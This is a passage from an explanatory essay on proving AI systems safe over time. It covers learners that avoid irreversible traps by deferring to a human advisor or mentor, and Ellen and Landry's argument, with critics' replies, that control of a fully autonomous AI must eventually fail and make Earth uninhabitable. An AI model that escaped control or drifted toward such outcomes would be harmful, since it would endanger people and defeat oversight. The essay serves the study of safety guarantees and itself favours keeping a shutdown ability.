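The worst allowed rates are $a = 0.02$, $r = 0.7$ and $f = 0.01$. With these, the machine has an average of 70 repairs and lasts an average of 71 × 50 + 100 = 3,650 hours, or five months. With the best rates, $a = 0.01$, $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.001$, it averages 900 repairs and 901 × 100 + 1,000 = 91,100 hours, or more than ten years. The probability of failure within the first year is about 91% with the worst rates and 9% with the best. Someone deciding whether to buy the machine needs to know which is closer to the truth, not just that it will eventually fail.

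### Cosmic rays and human values

Michael Cohen, who later worked with Bengio on the guardrail theorems, asked in a forum post whether designers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit. He had recently proved, under certain assumptions, that one type of agent becomes harmless with probability 1 as time goes on. In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, he wrote that he would prefer an agent that is safe for its entire life, but that such safety seems very hard to prove for any agent.

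His argument starts with a very well-designed agent that learns what people value and correctly understands what counts as evidence about their values. With the right sequence of observations, such an agent could come to believe almost anything about human values, presumably even that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, so there is a positive probability that they will flip exactly the bits needed to write that sequence. So nobody can say that the agent is safe for its entire life with probability 1.

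The argument doesn't apply to the limit. Over a long period, the fraction of flipped bits approaches a small constant, and Cohen expected a competent learner to cope with that much noise. He said he was willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays, but he was worried about what designers could hope to prove.

One reader took Cohen to mean that the agent was certain to become unsafe, and objected that an event can be possible without its probability ever approaching 1. Cohen replied that he meant only that the probability of danger is above zero. Another reader thought the title claimed too much, since the post shows only that nobody yet has a stronger result. The second reader suggested looking for a bound of the form "by time $T$, the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible performance with probability at least $1 - \delta$", which seemed achievable in simple environments but probably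 not in general ones.

Cohen's example rules out a probability of exactly zero, which supporters of probability bounds don't need. If the false evidence required 100 particular bits to flip, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance, the risk would be $10^{-600}$. Ord and colleagues would say that the chance of a mistake in this reasoning is vastly larger. Cosmic rays give no reason to think a bound of one in a billion for a century of operation is impossible, and such a bound would be neither safety with probability 1 nor safety only in the limit.

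### Why learners fall into traps

A more serious obstacle is that a learner may have to make a fatal mistake to discover that it is fatal. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one state, action $a$ earns a reward of 1 every time, and action $b$ leads to a *trap*, a second state where the reward is 0 forever. In another possible world, $a$ and $b$ are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't do well in both. If it tosses a coin, it loses half the possible reward on average in each.

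Most theorems about learning avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent gets a fresh start after every episode. Others define regret by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position, so past mistakes don't count. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent can then count as successful even if it goes to Hell on its first move in "Heaven or Hell", their version of the example. Once it is there, every action is as good as any other. The agent also counts as successful under *asymptotic optimality*, which considers only how well it does eventually.

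Kosoy adds that learners designed to meet such standards in general environments enter every trap they encounter, because they explore by trying actions at random. This is acceptable in a video game but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot, unless a simulation is accurate enough for safe training.

### An advisor who knows where the traps are

No algorithm can avoid unknown traps without outside knowledge, so Kosoy lets the agent ask an advisor, usually a person. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can act or hand the decision to the advisor and watch what they do. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a best action with probability greater than some small number $\epsilon$.

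This allows the advisor to be quite incompetent. In a problem with no traps, an advisor who chose actions at random would qualify, so an agent that always delegated might perform badly. The agent has to learn which of the advisor's possible actions are good.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the advisor behaves. From time to time it picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether *every* hypothesis still on the list gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in that state. If so, the action can't lead to a trap, because the advisor never enters one. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor. It removes any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

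In the two-action example, one hypothesis is that $b$ leads to the trap and the advisor always picks $a$, and the other swaps the two actions. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates. The advisor picks $a$, which is impossible under the second hypothesis, so the agent drops that hypothesis and takes $a$ from then on without delegating again.

Kosoy's theorem limits the agent's regret over its whole future, including anything it loses in traps. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so the agent in effect plans about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. If the list has $N$ hypotheses and there are $|A|$ actions, the regret, as a fraction of the maximum reward, is at most

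$$C\left(N^6 \ln N \left(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon} + |A|\right)(\bar t + 1)\,(1-\gamma)\right)^{1/4},$$

where $\bar t$ measures how costly ordinary, non-fatal mistakes are and $C$ is a constant that the paper doesn't calculate. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on regret falls by a factor of 10, while the number of times it asks for help grows by about the same factor.

A bound on this kind of regret protects against traps. If the bound is 1% of the maximum reward, and falling into a trap would lose half of that maximum, the agent can fall into one early in its life with probability at most about 2%. Kosoy therefore told Cohen that her method is safe "not just asymptotically". The formula gives a bound for each planning horizon, but the horizon has to be very long before the bound rules anything out. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, the advisor takes a best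 action at least 10% of the time, $C$ is 1 and ordinary mistakes lose no reward. The bound drops below 100% only when the agent plans 28 million steps ahead. With 1,000 hypotheses, it takes about $8 \times 10^{19}$ steps. The agent may do much better than this in practice, as it does in the two-action example, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

The conditions on the advisor also exclude some advisors who do nothing wrong. If a disaster is approaching that the advisor can't stop, such as an attack by another AI system, every delay risks a permanent loss, so the advisor fails the first condition. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Kosoy mentions an extension that lets the advisor lose long-term value with a small probability. She wants this because a powerful AI system might need to prevent disasters that people can't.

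The theorem also assumes a finite number of states. For richer environments, Kosoy suggested assuming a *baseline policy*, such as the advisor's, whose trajectory never strays too far from a target trajectory except in a catastrophe, with distance measured by the time it would take to get back. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn might be ten minutes from where it should be, and the assumption would limit such delays. Someone objected that this is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy replied that most actions that seem reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately.

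She may be right about most actions, but small risks add up here too. The approximation would have to be good enough over the agent's whole lifetime, which is a much stronger requirement than being good enough on a typical day.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A surgical robot never sees exactly the same patient twice, so a finite list of states describes its work poorly. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and use similarity between them. The agent can ask a mentor what to do. Its regret is the difference between the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point and the reward the agent earns, with each following its own trajectory. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent misses almost all the reward the mentor would have earned.

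The main assumption is *local generalization*, which means that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar state. Let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action in state $s$, and $P(s, a)$ the distribution of the next state after action $a$. For some constant $L$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\|P(s, \pi^m(s)) - P(s, \pi^m(s'))\|_{TV} \le L\,\|s - s'\|.$$

The left side is the largest change in the probability of any event when the advice meant for $s'$ replaces the right advice in $s$. For example, a 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, the assumption could fail unless the description of the states put those two spots far apart. Without this assumption, no algorithm can reliably avoid catastrophes.

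The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm when its situation is close to one where the mentor chose the same action. Otherwise it asks. Plaut and colleagues prove that over $T$ steps, if $n$ numbers describe a state, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

This is slower than $T$, so the average loss per step and the rate of questions both tend to zero as $T$ grows.

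A falling average would not prevent catastrophe. If the agent added a catastrophe risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ at each step, the average would tend to zero as runs became longer, but a run of 10,000 steps would have a 1% risk at every step and would almost certainly end in disaster. Plaut and colleagues therefore first prove that the *total* added risk shrinks, roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The agent can lose the reward from all $T$ steps through an early mistake, so the total regret can be $T$ times as large as the total added risk, which gives the exponent above.

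The total risk is lower when the designer plans a longer run, because the agent then applies a stricter test of what counts as familiar. It doesn't fall as a given run goes on. The theorem covers the whole path, but the guarantee that the risk becomes small is again about a limit, this time of longer and longer planned runs. When one number describes each state, halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many steps. With six numbers, as for the drone, it takes about 16,000 times as many, and with ten, about four million.

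Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs to judge perfectly how similar two situations are, an unsolved problem, and to observe the state completely. It is also guaranteed only to do about as well as its mentor, so a robot mentored by a surgeon who loses one patient in a hundred may lose as many. Kosoy's agent can end up better than its advisor, because it learns to pick the best of the advisor's safe actions.

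Both theorems show that an agent can learn in a world with traps without falling into them, if somebody already knows how to avoid them. Experienced surgeons mostly know how to avoid the traps in surgery, but there may be nobody with that knowledge when an AI system designs new organisms or runs an economy.

### The argument that control must fail eventually

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry think guarantees about the path don't address the main danger. They argue that a fully autonomous AI would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever its original goals. If they are right, even an AI proven safe for its first year or decade would eventually do this.

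Remmelt's *Limits to Control* defines a fully autonomous AI as a collection of artificial parts that keeps learning and maintains itself without people or other organic life. It counts as safe if the conditions it creates stay within the range people need to survive. "Long term" means forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice.

The argument has four premises. An AI system can't track or correct all its effects on the world, since its sensors, actuators and models are limited. Its parts wear out, so it must keep making new ones. Parts whose side effects happen to help similar parts survive or multiply will become more common, even if nobody, including the AI system, intends this. Machines also do well in conditions that people can't survive, such as extreme temperatures, little oxygen and toxic chemicals. Over time, then, the machines' effects would shift the environment towards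 what machines need. Ellen and Landry call this *substrate-needs convergence*.

The whole argument depends on a further premise, that resisting this selection takes more control than any possible system could have. In his summary of the argument, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Will Petillo takes no position on whether it is true, though he became less sceptical as he came to understand it. He does not include the proof of this premise. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, a supporter gave none and replied that people first have to understand the shape of the argument, which had taken others several long calls. Ellen later started a project to formalise the reasoning because nobody had yet stated it as a mathematical theorem. One idea was to study simplified functions that thoroughly mix their inputs, and ask how far a controller could keep their outputs within bounds.

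Critics mostly attack the premise about control. In the discussion of Petillo's post, one critic accepts that small errors are inevitable but denies that they must build up. This critic argues that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that an AI system could keep backups, avoid operating at the edge of its abilities, and use its intelligence to cancel out errors. Another critic suspects that the argument relies on infinite time, in which everything possible happens, and says that for the drift to matter sooner, the AI system would have to be too incompetent to monitor and correct it. Petillo replied that the argument doesn't assume infinite time, and that the task is supposed to be impossible for any system, however competent.

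A defender of the argument pointed out that a panel blew off a Boeing 737 Max in flight even after two crashes of that model had led to closer oversight. Failures happen where nobody thought to look, and a model used for control is always simpler than the world. Another reply was that backups work well in aviation partly because the software doesn't keep changing, whereas a learning system constantly changes itself.

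A simple model helps to show what each side needs. Suppose harmful side effects add 1 unit of damage a year, and people could not survive more than 20 units. With no correction, they have 20 years. But suppose the AI system repairs 10% of the existing damage each year. If $x_t$ is the damage in year $t$,

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + 1.$$

The damage then levels off at 10 units, because yearly repairs match the new damage. So a constant push in one direction doesn't necessarily make the system drift without limit.

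Random shocks complicate this. If they are normally distributed and the damage varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the damage will eventually exceed 20 units with probability 1. But the probability that this happens within 1,000 years is below $10^{-20}$, so disaster can be certain in the limit even when the risk is negligible over any period people might plan for.

Ellen and Landry's best reply is that some damage goes undetected, and that selection favours the effects that correction misses. If 1% of the damage in the example escapes repair, that damage alone reaches 20 units after 2,000 years. It could reach that level much sooner if the parts that cause it multiply. This is a serious concern about any self-maintaining system, but it depends on rates that nobody has measured. To show that control must fail, Ellen and Landry would need to prove a lower limit on the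 damage that escapes every possible method of correction. The known limits on sensors and models show only that correction is imperfect.

### Tasks that end and systems that stay

A guarantee about the path can be enough for a task that ends. If a surgical robot operates for three hours and someone then switches it off, its long-run behaviour doesn't matter. The guarantee does have to cover the state in which the task ends, because a car can meet the requirement not to crash within an hour and still be one metre from a wall at full speed when the hour is up.

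A series of shorter guarantees can cover a longer task. The certificates Dalrymple wanted for ARIA's programme suit this approach because they show that if some condition holds at one time, the probability of a later condition lies in a given range. If each period ends in a state from which the next proof can start, the total risk is at most the sum of the risks for each period. Dalrymple also wanted a more cautious backup policy to take over whenever the verifier could not confirm that the main policy was safe.

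Risk accumulates over time even when a machine is checked repeatedly. Suppose a mechanic restores the three-state machine to Normal after every three-hour shift. At the worst rates, the machine has a 36% chance of failing at some point in 1,000 shifts, compared with 56% if it ran for the same 3,000 hours without the mechanic. If the limit of 0.001 applied to the whole series, the operator could run only two shifts. Checks help more when they can detect a rise in risk and someone can then stop the machine.

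Checks can also miss slow drift if each one compares the system only with its recent past. Suppose a car passes its yearly inspection if its brakes are at most 5% weaker than the year before. Brakes that at first slow the car at 6 m/s² could be down to 2.9 m/s² after 14 years without failing an inspection. Comparing them with a fixed minimum each year would prevent this as long as the inspector measures the right quantity, but Ellen and Landry are concerned about quantities that nobody thought to measure.

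Even a guarantee about the limit can be useful if every error is recoverable. A program that recommends films may make hundreds of bad suggestions while it learns, and its users lose little.

Long-run guarantees matter most when nobody can end the deployment, as with an engineered microbe released into the ocean or an AI system running a power grid that has become too complex for people to operate themselves. A one-year bound covers only the beginning of the risk, and checking again the next year is of little use if no one can act on the result. Such a system needs a certificate that holds for all time, or risks that shrink fast enough for their total to stay small. If engineers can't provide either, they can still keep the ability to switch the system off, so that the deployment becomes a series of finite tasks.
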